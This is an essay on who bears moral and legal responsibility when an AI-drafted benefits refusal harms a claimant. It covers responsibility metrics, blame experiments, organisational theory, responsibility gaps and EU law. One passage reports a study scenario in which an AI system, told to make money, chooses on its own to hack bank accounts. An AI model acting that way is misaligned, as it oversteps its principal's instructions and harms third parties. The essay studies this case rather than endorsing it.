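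The claimant doesn't have to resent Ana any less after learning that the engineers were careless too. Compensation, however, has a fixed total. If the refusal cost her six months' benefit, she is owed six months' benefit in total, and whatever the agency pays reduces what she could claim from anyone else. That may be why it seems so natural to think of responsibility as a fixed total to be divided.

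### A measure of causal standing

There is a formal way to grade contributions without assuming a fixed sum. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the idea that an outcome depends on something if it wouldn't have happened without it. In an election won 6–5, the result depends on each winning vote. In one won 11–0, it depends on no single vote, though it would be odd to say that nobody's vote helped to cause it. They therefore count a vote as a cause if the result would depend on it after some changes to the other votes. Let *k* be the smallest number of changes needed. The degree of responsibility is then

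1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

Anything that isn't a cause scores 0 for responsibility. In the 6–5 election, each winning voter scores 1, because their vote is decisive without anyone else switching sides (*k* = 0). In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given winner's vote became decisive (*k* = 5), so each winner scores 1/6.

Four possible arrangements in Ana's office give these scores:

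| Arrangement | Fewest changes needed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal needs both the system's recommendation and Ana's signature | 0 | 1 for each |
| Either of two officers' signatures is enough, and both sign | 1 | 1/2 for each officer |
| Any one of ten officers' signatures is enough, and all ten sign | 9 | 1/10 for each officer |
| Ana signs, but the software would have sent the refusal the next day anyway | 1 | 1/2 for Ana |

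In the first arrangement, the two scores add up to 2. The system's essential part in the refusal takes nothing away from Ana's.

Ana may not know which arrangement she works under. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the refusal needs her signature and the system's recommendation, and a 0.3 chance that a second officer is also signing and either signature is enough. Her expected score is

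0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.85

Chockler and Halpern call this expected score the "degree of blame". They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, where only one has live bullets and none of them knows who. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But before firing, each had a one in ten chance of having the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

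Ana's 0.85 is her score for the outcome "this claimant is refused", but the harm is that a sick claimant is refused. If Ana thought there was a one in 20 chance that the claimant was still ill, independent of how the office handles signatures, her score for that harm would be 0.05 × 0.85, or about 0.04. Chockler and Halpern note that what someone should have known can matter more than what she believed. If an officer with Ana's training should have seen the unexplained gap and put the chance at one in two, the score rises tenfold to about 0.43. Most of the dispute about Ana would be over the probability that the claimant was still ill.

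Even the second kind of score doesn't measure moral fault, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives they had. They say that Truman was certainly in part responsible, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that to decide whether he acted wrongly we would also have to consider what else he could have done. In the first arrangement, Ana scores 1 whether she glanced, checked or argued for an hour. If the gap arose because the claimant moved house, the system would have recommended payment without the move. The move therefore scores 1 as well, though nobody would blame the claimant for losing her income.

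The measure would also be easy to exploit. If the agency had ten officers glance at every draft and made any one signature sufficient, each officer's score would fall from 1 to 1/10, even though each was as careless as before and the claimant was no better off. Kaiserman objects on similar grounds. The measure gives an assassin a lower score when either bullet would have killed the victim than when it took both, but Kaiserman thinks the assassin is more responsible when his own bullet was enough. He suspects that the measure appeals to people because of the pie fallacy. The charge is only partly fair, because the scores can add up to more than 1, but it does explain why the measure dilutes responsibility when more people could each bring about the outcome alone.

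The scores are still useful for preventing the next wrong refusal. If a contribution scores 1, changing it alone would have prevented this refusal, so the agency can compare the cost of changing each such contribution. A later paper, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), addresses the problem that too many things count as causes. It reviews a refined definition of causation that takes into account what is normal or typical. People often move house, so under such a definition the claimant's move should stand out less as a cause than a system that treats moving house as a recovery.

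The measure also predicts people's judgments of responsibility fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey, describes an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which groups played a game that involved counting triangles. The Chockler–Halpern measure predicted how much responsibility participants assigned to each player better than either a simple test of whether the result depended on that player or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right answer. This makes the measure more promising as a description of how people divide responsibility than as a guide to how they should divide it.

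### How observers divide responsibility

In 2023, Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy asked people about drivers whose cars had a warning system. Participants held the system partly responsible for the outcome if it used AI, but not if it was purely mechanical, even though they regarded both as mere tools.

Newer experiments vary how much the AI decides. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, first had 50 people read about a user who tells an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants on average rated the AI 80 and the user 42 as causes of the losses. For blame, they rated the AI 78 and the user 45.

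About 160 other people then read one of three versions of the story:

| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and told the AI to hack | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants rated each party on a separate scale, and the average ratings add up to about 134 in the first version and 123 in the other two, so they weren't dividing a fixed 100 points of blame. The user's rating fell sharply when the AI chose the method, but that is easy to justify without assuming a fixed total of blame, because asking a machine to make money is much less bad than ordering it to rob people.

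Another of Carro and Lagnado's findings is harder to justify. When the story included the developer, participants saw the developer as a strong cause and the user as less of a cause than when the story left the developer out, but the AI's rating didn't fall. If the user did the same thing in both stories, this looks like the pie fallacy. However, mentioning a developer may have made participants think the user had less control, which could justify the user's lower rating.

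In these stories the person gives an instruction and the AI then acts, whereas Ana signs after the system has finished. Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the person carried it out. Participants then consistently saw the person as more of a cause, even when she did the same thing the AI had done in the original story. This suggests people would see Ana as more of a cause than the system, though hacking a bank on an AI's instructions is very different from signing a draft at work.

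Liu and Li used a case more like hers in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026). They divided 300 adults aged 18 to 35 equally among three accounts of a legal decision that had given too little weight to mitigating information. In the first, AI only found and organised documents for a human reviewer. In the second, it recommended a decision, which the reviewer could inspect and change. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

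On a seven-point scale, responsibility ratings for the reviewer fell from 5.56 in the first account to 4.44 in the second and 3.87 in the third, while ratings for the AI rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then 4.76. In the third account, participants held the AI more responsible than the person who confirmed its decision.

We can't tell whether the participants reasoned well, because the three accounts differed in several ways. As the AI did more, the reviewer had less authority and fewer chances to intervene, both good reasons to hold her less responsible. The rating scale also mixed blame with legal responsibility and duties to prevent error. To find out whether people excuse a reviewer merely because an AI did the reasoning, an experiment would have to keep her powers the same and change only who wrote the analysis.

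The reviewer's limited role in the third account also matters. That reviewer is like an Ana whose agency told her only to look for blunders. If Ana was supposed to read the records and chose not to, people could easily judge her more responsible than either of the other two versions of her.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem at first to have found the opposite of Liu and Li. In four experiments, a total of 1,801 participants read about a two-member team at a bank. The team had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants, and the stories didn't say which member had caused it. Participants assigned more responsibility to a person whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was human. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, and it appeared even when participants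 imagined themselves as the person.

The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Liu and Li compared a person who has a little help from AI with one who has a lot. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. A person could be less responsible with a lot of help from AI than with a little, and still more responsible than if a human colleague had given the same help.

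Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy, since participants saw the AI as more constrained than a human teammate. How much participants saw the AI as having a mind, which the experiments also measured, didn't explain the effect. The researchers didn't preregister the experiments, so readers can't check the analyses against an earlier plan, but the effect went in the same direction in every experiment.

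When nobody knows who made a mistake, people tend to assume the human did. This is bad for Ana if the agency kept no logs, because the mistake in her case began with the system and she could need the records to show it.

However, people's ratings don't necessarily predict what they will do. In a preregistered experiment, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let participants spend their own money to punish real people who had behaved selfishly. Some of these people had first received advice from an AI or a human, and others had received none. Consistent with what Nyilasy and colleagues found, participants rated selfish people as more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice than if they had followed a human's, but didn't punish them more.

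The content of the advice did affect punishment. Participants punished selfish people less if the advice had encouraged selfishness, and more if it had encouraged generosity, than if those people had received no advice. So an officer who follows a bad recommendation may get some leniency regardless of its source, and one who rejects a good recommendation can expect harsher punishment. Officers who know this have the same incentive as the radiologists to go along with a system they doubt.

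### Credit and blame

In 2023, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed that generative AI creates an asymmetry between credit and blame. Someone who gets a good result from such a tool may deserve little credit, because she contributed little skill or effort. But she can still deserve blame for a harmful result if she was careless, since carelessness takes no skill.

We can test this with the earlier figures for Ana's and the system's errors in 1,000 files. Suppose she has time to read each file but signs every draft without looking. The drafts compare as follows with what she would have decided by reading carefully on her own:

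| | Ana would have been right | Ana would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | 850 files | 100 files |
| System is wrong | 30 files | 20 files |

Credit and blame are asymmetric in this case, because Ana deserves almost no credit for the agency's 950 correct decisions, but we can blame her for up to 30 of the 50 wrong ones. Without the system, she would have made a mistake in 100 of the files that were decided correctly. In the other 850, she could have reached the right answer herself but didn't do the work. She would have avoided 30 of the wrong decisions by reading carefully. The remaining 20 would have gone wrong however carefully she read, though we can still criticise her for not looking.

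But it disappears once Ana does her job by reading every file and overriding only the drafts that rely on an unexplained gap. She still corrects 20 errors and creates six. The asymmetry now favours her, because she deserves credit for the 20 corrections, without which the claimants would have received the wrong decision, and little blame for the six errors, which came from a sensible policy.

The original asymmetry therefore has less to do with AI than it first appears. A professor who puts her name to an assistant's work without reading it deserves no credit if it is good and some blame if it is full of errors. Similarly, we blame drivers for running red lights but don't praise them for stopping. When a job includes a duty to check, people earn little praise for doing the minimum and blame for neglecting the duty. AI makes this asymmetry much more common because it produces good work for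 people who have done almost nothing but still have the same duty to check it.

The evidence on whether ordinary people see credit and blame this way is thin. In the study of car warning systems, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy found that the AI received more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver didn't. That fits the proposal, since the AI shares the credit for success and the person is left with more of the blame for failure. Nyilasy and colleagues, Liu and Li, and Carro and Lagnado asked only about bad outcomes. Leib and colleagues also included generous behaviour, but they measured how much participants punished it, which was hardly at all. A better test would describe an officer who signs an AI's draft after a fixed amount of checking, vary only whether the decision turns out to be right, and ask how much credit or blame she deserves.

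## Assigning responsibility in organisations, and where the organisational chart fails

When the claimant complains, someone at the benefits agency will look up who decides disability claims and find Ana's name. The agency is unlikely to calculate a responsibility score or run a survey. On the organisational-chart view, Ana's position is enough to make her responsible, because responsibility for a decision lies with whoever holds the office authorised to make it.

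### What the chart gets right

In a 1979 paper, the philosopher Peter French described how people's actions at work become corporate decisions. He thought every corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is a chart of offices, showing who reports to whom and who may decide what. The other is a set of recognition rules for telling whether something counts as a corporate decision. Some of these rules are procedural, such as a rule that the board must ratify what a committee proposes. Others are basic policies that a decision has to fit.

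In Ana's agency, a refusal becomes official when an authorised officer signs it under the benefit rules. If Ana told the claimant at a bus stop that she would get no more money, the agency would not have refused the claim. Her signature makes a draft the agency's decision no matter who or what wrote it, so the chart picture applies to drafts written by AI too. French used his account to argue that a corporation can itself be morally responsible, not to put all the blame on the person who signs. The chart picture borrows his explanation of how a decision becomes official and adds that whoever made it official is responsible for it.

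There are practical reasons to name an owner for each decision. Ana knows that the file is hers and what she has to do with it, the claimant knows whom to ask, and Ana has an incentive to take care because she can't assume that somebody else will. If two officers shared the file, each might think the other had phoned the clinic. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, point out that traffic rules work similarly. A give-way sign settles which driver has to wait, so after a collision we can tell who is responsible.

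These are reasons to assign duties in advance, so they support role-based responsibility, which doesn't settle who is to blame. The give-way sign works because the driver who has to wait can see the other car and can brake.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson pointed out that many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. Under the organisational chart, responsibility falls to Ana because of the powers of her office, but most of what went wrong happened elsewhere, among the engineers, the manager who set the quota, and a purchasing team that bought the system without testing it on incomplete records.

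Some people instead hold the head of the organisation responsible for everything done below them. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observes that leaders who "take responsibility" in this way typically suffer few consequences, and that the search for others at fault often stops there. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, objects that blaming only the organisation makes everyone in it equally to blame or equally excused. An officer who had warned her manager about gaps in records would be judged the same as the manager who ignored her.

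Thompson thinks we can hold individuals responsible in organisations much more often than people suppose, if we stop accepting certain excuses. One is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". This is often true in an office, where one officer can easily replace another. But if it excuses Ana, it also excuses the colleague who would have signed in her place, and by the same reasoning everyone else in the office, so nobody is responsible.

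Senior people more often say that they didn't know. Thompson replies that an executive is responsible if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if she didn't foresee what a particular subordinate would do. Such mistakes are likely when people have strong incentives to finish quickly. Ana's manager couldn't have predicted this refusal, but anyone who gives officers five minutes per file should expect them to miss things.

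Officials also say that they had no choice, usually meaning that they didn't choose which options they had. Thompson's example is a regulator that had to allow risky deep-water drilling but could still have insisted that the oil companies spend more on safety. If the legislature cut the agency's budget, the manager may have been unable to avoid a quota of 80 files, but she could still have excluded the files with gaps from the quota.

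Describing the failure precisely also helps to identify who is responsible. We may find nobody who caused "the environmental harm from an oil spill", but we may well find the people who left out the usual safety precautions on the well. Similarly, it is not obvious who is responsible when an agency wrongly refuses sick people, but if the failure is that nobody tested the software on incomplete records before March, only a few people could be responsible.

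Thompson accepts that even after we have blamed everyone as far as we fairly can, a large disaster may exceed the sum of what they did. But if responsibility isn't a fixed total, individual shares don't have to add up to the disaster. Still, each person may have made only a small mistake while the harm is enormous, in which case no one deserves blame in proportion to the harm.

### Blame that lands on the nearest person

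People can also blame the wrong person because she is the easiest to see. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. The operator becomes a moral crumple zone when she takes the blame for what the technological system did, despite having had limited control over it, and so protects the system.

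Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and let water drain out. Backup pipes couldn't replace it because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator, so they had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and turned off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

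Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made it worse. But managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks that the filters were clogging, and had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. The designers had also built a control room that gave the operators wrong information about something critical.

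The organisational chart itself can create a crumple zone. According to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), American aviation rules make pilots legally responsible for a plane even while software is flying it, and courts have consistently upheld this. The rule has the advantages of a named owner, but the pilot remains responsible however little she controls.

Sometimes the person nearest the machine does deserve blame, though. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers badly. She was at fault, and concentrating on her made it easier to overlook the company. Blaming Ana would be similarly fair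 if she had plenty of time and only glanced at the draft, as long as the inquiry didn't end with her. If she had only five minutes, her position would be closer to that of the operators at Three Mile Island.

### Oversight on paper

Many governments rely on a person in Ana's position to make the use of algorithms acceptable. In a 2022 article, the legal and technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that the evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's errors. In his view, the policies therefore make faulty systems look legitimate and let agencies and suppliers avoid answering for them.

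Suppose a newspaper reports that Ana's agency uses software that misreads medical records. The agency can truthfully reply that a trained officer reviews every refusal, but this will reassure only readers who don't know about the 80 files. According to Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, such an officer must be able to follow the system's proposals, be familiar enough with how it works, give due weight to the moral and legal aspects of each case, and have enough time to review each decision properly. Ana doesn't have enough time, and she probably isn't familiar enough with how the system works. Buddeberg adds that if nobody understands why a system reaches its conclusions, the person overseeing it can at best explain what others meant it to do.

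An imperfect check can still be better than none. On the figures used earlier, an officer who overrode drafts that relied on unexplained gaps would reduce the errors in 1,000 files from 50 to 36. Green can accept this, because his complaint is that agencies adopt oversight rules without finding out whether they work. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight would be effective, and get public approval before it starts. Under his proposal, Ana's agency would have had to test its officers on drafts with planted errors before buying the system, and officers with five minutes a file would probably have failed.

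### A refusal that most of the panel opposes

Suppose the agency now decides that disputed claims are too important to leave to one officer and sets up a panel of three: the AI system, Ana and a medical adviser. Under the rules, the panel must refuse a claim if two premises are true: the records are complete enough to decide from, and they show that the claimant can work. The panel votes on each premise, and the results determine the decision.

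| | Are the records complete enough? | Do they show she can work? | Should the agency refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Medical adviser | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both premises pass by two votes to one, so the agency refuses the claim. But both humans on the three-member panel think it should pay. With a third premise, each member could reject a different one, and the panel would refuse a claim that all three members thought it should pay. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

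Changing the panel's composition can make matters worse, even if the remaining people vote exactly as before. Suppose each person accepts each premise in half of all disputed files, independently of the other people and of their own vote on the other premise. A panel of three people would refuse 25 per cent of the claims. If the agency replaced one of them with a system that always voted yes, a yes from either remaining person would be enough to accept a premise, and the panel would refuse about 56 per cent.

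It is unclear who is responsible for the refusal. Ana can say that she thought the claimant couldn't work, and the adviser can say that he thought the records were incomplete. Only the AI was in favour of refusing, and most people wouldn't hold an AI accountable. Philip Pettit used cases in which every member opposed the group's decision to argue that there may be no individual to hold responsible.

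Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, thought such conclusions were drawn too quickly. On the account they use in *Voids or Fragmentation*, a person is responsible for an outcome if she is a minimally autonomous agent, contributed causally to it, and had a reasonable alternative that would have made her less likely to contribute. Ana's vote on the first premise was a cause, because the premise would have failed without it, and she could have voted no. The adviser could also have stopped the refusal, by voting no on the second premise. Braham and van Hees therefore see no gap in responsibility.

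To vote strategically, Ana would have had to say the records were incomplete when she believed they were complete. Braham and van Hees think strategic voting like this is a reasonable option, and it may be for members of a hiring committee. But we would usually discipline an officer who records a false finding of fact to get the result she wants, even when the result is good. Pettit seems closer to the truth about a benefits panel, unless its members had an honest way to stop the refusal, such as sending the file back with a note that most of them opposed the outcome. If they had one and didn't use it, they can't blame the voting rule.

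The agency could avoid the problem by having the panel vote directly on whether to refuse, and the claimant would then be paid. But a majority would still have agreed on each point, that the records were complete and that they showed she could work, so the payment would be hard to explain to the next claimant with the same file. An organisation that wants to apply its reasons consistently will sometimes have to reach a conclusion that most of its members reject.

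In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Pettit take this to show that an organisation can have views that aren't simply those of its members. They argue that an organisation can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the reasons on each side and can control what it does. On this view, the benefits agency is responsible for refusing the claim, even if no member of the panel is.

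This is a good answer to the claimant, who wants a response from someone able to restore her income. Thompson doubts that it matters much, since we can fine an organisation or make it pay compensation without deciding whether it is a moral agent. When we do hold it responsible, people inside it still bear much of the burden and have to make the changes. List and Pettit don't offer group responsibility as a substitute for individual responsibility. Somebody at the agency chose to have the panel vote on premises and gave one of the three votes to the software, and that person can be responsible for the choice even if she never saw the file.

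### Gaps, fragments and dictators

Braham and van Hees also prove a general result about group decisions. They say a procedure has a void, or gap, if it can lead to an outcome with some feature that nobody is responsible for. Responsibility is fragmented if the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it.

In their example of fragmentation, a committee is tied between three candidates, and the chair's vote gives the job to Ben. Ben and Alice both work on social choice theory, while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for appointing a social choice theorist, but not for appointing a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

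The theorem is that a procedure that never leaves a gap in responsibility and never fragments it must have a dictator, meaning someone who can force any possible outcome whatever the others do. In the chart picture, one person is responsible for everything, which the theorem rules out for any group without a dictator.

Formally, Ana is a dictator when she decides alone, because she can press either button whatever the system recommends, and this is why the chart seems to work so well for her. But Braham and van Hees assume that people know the relevant facts about their decision, and Ana didn't. She also can't force any outcome that has no button, such as keeping the payments going while someone telephones the clinic. If her power to override the system is only nominal, she isn't a dictator even in the formal sense.

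The result shows only that every procedure without a dictator allows some situation with a gap or fragmentation, not that every group decision has one. Braham and van Hees consider only individuals, so someone who accepts that groups can be agents can fill a gap by holding the group responsible. They would rather accept fragmentation than gaps or dictators, and they think much of it is harmless because people who played different parts should answer for different things.

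However, fragmentation can make a person responsible for an outcome that conflicts with her values. Their example is the American presidential election of 2000, in which some people voted for Ralph Nader in states that George W. Bush narrowly won. On their account, these voters share responsibility for Bush's victory, because voting for Al Gore would have made it less likely. Yet most of them were politically much closer to Gore than to Bush. To avoid that responsibility, they would have had to vote against their beliefs, much as Ana would have had to on the panel.

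### Responsible for the lack of anyone responsible

Jiang and Naumov deal with responsibility gaps by asking who is responsible for the gap itself. They count someone as responsible for a harm only if she could have guaranteed that it wouldn't happen, whatever anyone else did. For example, two factories beside a river each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms will kill the fish. Factory A decides first whether to dump its waste, and B knows what A did. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible. If A dumps, nobody is responsible. B can no longer save the fish, and A couldn't have guaranteed their survival because B might have dumped anyway.

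But by holding back, A could have left the outcome to B and so guaranteed that somebody would be responsible if the fish died. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A "second-order responsible", meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the harm.

Ana's office can have the same structure. Suppose the system drafts a wrong refusal that Ana will catch only if she has enough time and reads carefully. The manager sets the quota, then Ana decides how carefully to read. If the manager allows enough time and Ana only glances, Ana is responsible. If the quota makes careful reading impossible, Ana can't prevent the refusal. The manager is then second-order responsible, because she could have ensured that Ana would be responsible for a wrong decision, though she couldn't have guaranteed a correct one, since Ana might have glanced anyway.

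If a minister had already cut the budget so much that no manager could allow enough time, the minister would be third-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that when each of *n* people acts once, in a known order, somebody is responsible at the *n*th level or below. Assigning responsibility by level usually identifies an individual, whereas blaming the smallest group that could have prevented the harm may let its members accuse each other.

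They also show that checking whether a given number of levels is enough belongs to a harder class of computational problem with each level added. A more practical limit is that managers act more than once. Ana's manager can see the backlog every week and change the quota, so she can't blame a minister's single decision for everything that follows.

We probably don't need the extra levels to blame the manager either. She escapes first-order responsibility only because the definition requires a guarantee. On Braham and van Hees's account, it is enough that she had a reasonable option that made her less likely to contribute, and she could have set a lower quota. Jiang and Naumov's idea is more useful for describing what she did. She made a wrong refusal more likely, and she also put Ana in a position where nobody could fairly blame Ana for it. The second wrong leaves the claimant without a person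 who could properly answer her.

### Whether AI adds anything new

The arguments about panels and factories don't depend on AI. In *Uncovering the gap* (2025), Llorca Albareda argues that responsibility gaps from AI reduce to one of two older problems. We face the problem of many hands if we keep looking for responsible individuals, and we have to accept that collectives can be responsible if we give up on individuals. Which problem we face depends on how we understand the agency of AI systems.

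For blame, this seems largely right. Some people built the system that misread the gap, others failed to test it, and others relied on it. We can ask the same questions about each of them that we would ask in an office without computers. The reduction works less well for answerability. When many clerks each handle part of a file, the clerk who did a particular step can usually explain it, if we can find her. But perhaps nobody can explain why the system read the gap as a recovery.

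### Where the law puts the decision

Courts and legislatures have to act before philosophers agree, and they have differed on where a decision is made. European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

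The Court held that producing the score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the case before it, a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone were treated as the decision-maker, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

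The Court based its ruling on what the outcome depended on in practice, rather than on the organisational chart, which assigned the decision to the bank. By the same reasoning, if Ana's colleagues sign nearly every draft, a lawyer could argue that the system's recommendation is the decision. The ruling concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't settle what happens inside one agency. But European regulators had already advised that an organisation can't avoid the rule through token human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

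Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for benefits count as high-risk, so the article would cover Ana's. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They now start in December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

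The article is better than requiring only a human signature, because it gives developers duties that Ana could never carry out. But it concerns whether people can oversee the system, so Green could still ask for evidence that they actually catch its errors.

In September 2026 California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. Such a ban ensures that a person is involved, but how much it protects workers depends on what that person has to do. If a manager only had to click once, the employer could attribute the software's decision to the manager without changing how it was made, and the worker would merely have a name to blame. A manager who had to examine the evidence herself and was free to reject the recommendation could reconsider the worker's case. The SCHUFA test would be a useful supplement because it would show whether managers ever reach a different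 result from the software.

### Looking beyond Ana

An inquiry into the refusal can also apply the control and knowledge conditions to other people. It should start with what each person could have changed and should have known at the time, whatever her place on the organisational chart.

| Person | What she could have changed | What she should have known |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Whether to open the records and report doubts | Gaps in records can have innocent causes |
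| Manager | The quota, and which files get extra time | Officers with five minutes will sign most drafts |
| Buyer | The tests required before purchase | The supplier had no error rates for incomplete files |
| Developer | How the system treats missing records and what the draft discloses | A missing record isn't evidence of recovery |

Each of them may have an excuse. The developer may have warned the agency never to use the system on incomplete files, in which case most of her responsibility depends on how clearly she said so. The buyer may have asked for error rates and received false ones. According to a review of Thompson's *Restoring Responsibility* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thompson places the main responsibility for an institution's failures on those who designed it. He holds that low-level officials still bear some responsibility, which he judges by what an average official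 could have achieved in the circumstances. An average officer could hardly have changed the quota, but she could have told her manager that gaps were causing trouble.

Investigators are often tempted to leave names out. Thompson criticises the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately assigning no individual blame. The commission wrote of a "failure of imagination" and of information that "was not shared", but didn't say who had failed to share it, so readers couldn't tell which offices needed changing. People need to know who did what even if they don't want to punish anyone. If Ana's agency concludes only that "lessons were not learned about incomplete records", it won't know whether to retrain officers, change the quota or return the software.

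Thompson proposes naming people in advance to monitor how the organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, when it works badly. They need both independence and knowledge, which can conflict because the people who know most about an office tend to have friends in it. In Ana's agency, an overseer who compared successful appeals by type of file each month might have noticed the pattern involving gaps after a few dozen refusals.

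Buddeberg extends responsibility further, drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that everyone who helps to sustain an unjust arrangement, or benefits from it, shares responsibility for changing it. Young thought that blaming individuals alone lets people excuse themselves by pleading ignorance, their employer's orders or powerlessness. Shared responsibility concerns what to do next and doesn't imply guilt. Ana's colleagues could therefore have a duty to speak up about the drafts even if none of them signed a wrong refusal. But a duty that everyone shares is easy to leave to others, so it works better alongside a named overseer than in place of one. The agency must also give the overseer the power to pause the software, or she will take the blame for the next failure with as little control over it as Ana had.

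## Deciding what is owed when no one is fully responsible

An inquiry might find that Ana, her manager, the buyer and the developer each have a good excuse. The claimant would still have gone months without income. Philosophers disagree about whether a harm like this can happen without anyone being responsible for it, and about what anyone would then owe the claimant.

### The responsibility-gap argument

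Traditionally, the people who make or operate a machine answer for what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that this breaks down for machines that learn, because nobody can predict what they will do. He thought it unrealistic to give such machines up, so society would face a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, set out his argument roughly as follows:

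1. When a system learns and adjusts itself without human intervention, people find it very difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control and predict.
2. A person can be morally responsible for what the system does only if she can control and predict it well enough.
3. So when people can't control or predict the system well enough, no human is responsible for what it does.

Matthias was writing about machines that act by themselves, whereas Ana's system drafts a conclusion and she adopts it. This difference hardly affects the first premise, since nobody can predict exactly what the software will write about a given file. But it changes the second, because the harm now comes from Ana's decision, and she can control her decision without being able to predict the advice she gets, as a minister can. For Ana, the second premise has to be that she is responsible only if she meets the control and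 knowledge conditions.

Given that premise, the software's unpredictability is no longer enough to produce a gap. Anyone who thinks there is a gap must also show that Ana couldn't have checked the draft properly, which depends mostly on the quota and on how much the draft disclosed. They must then show that the manager and the others have excuses too.

A responsibility gap can still arise when the person does everything well. Lang and colleagues imagine a radiologist who thinks a tumour may be malignant, while an AI system with a better record than his is highly confident that it is benign. He has perhaps overruled it before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The patient dies of the cancer. Without the AI, the radiologist would have stood by his own correct opinion. Lang and colleagues think he keeps the ordinary responsibilities of someone working with such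 a tool, but that part of the responsibility for the misdiagnosis belongs to nobody.

### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides the replies to this problem into three groups. Some people doubt that such gaps exist, some accept that they do but aren't very concerned, and some think we should be concerned.

Daniel Tigard, who is in the first group, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) against the assumption that technology creates a gap. He thinks we can hold an AI system to account much as we do people, by imposing sanctions, correcting its behaviour and seeing that it improves. An agency can correct its software, but that won't give the claimant what she wants, which is for someone to tell her why she lost her income and to give it back.

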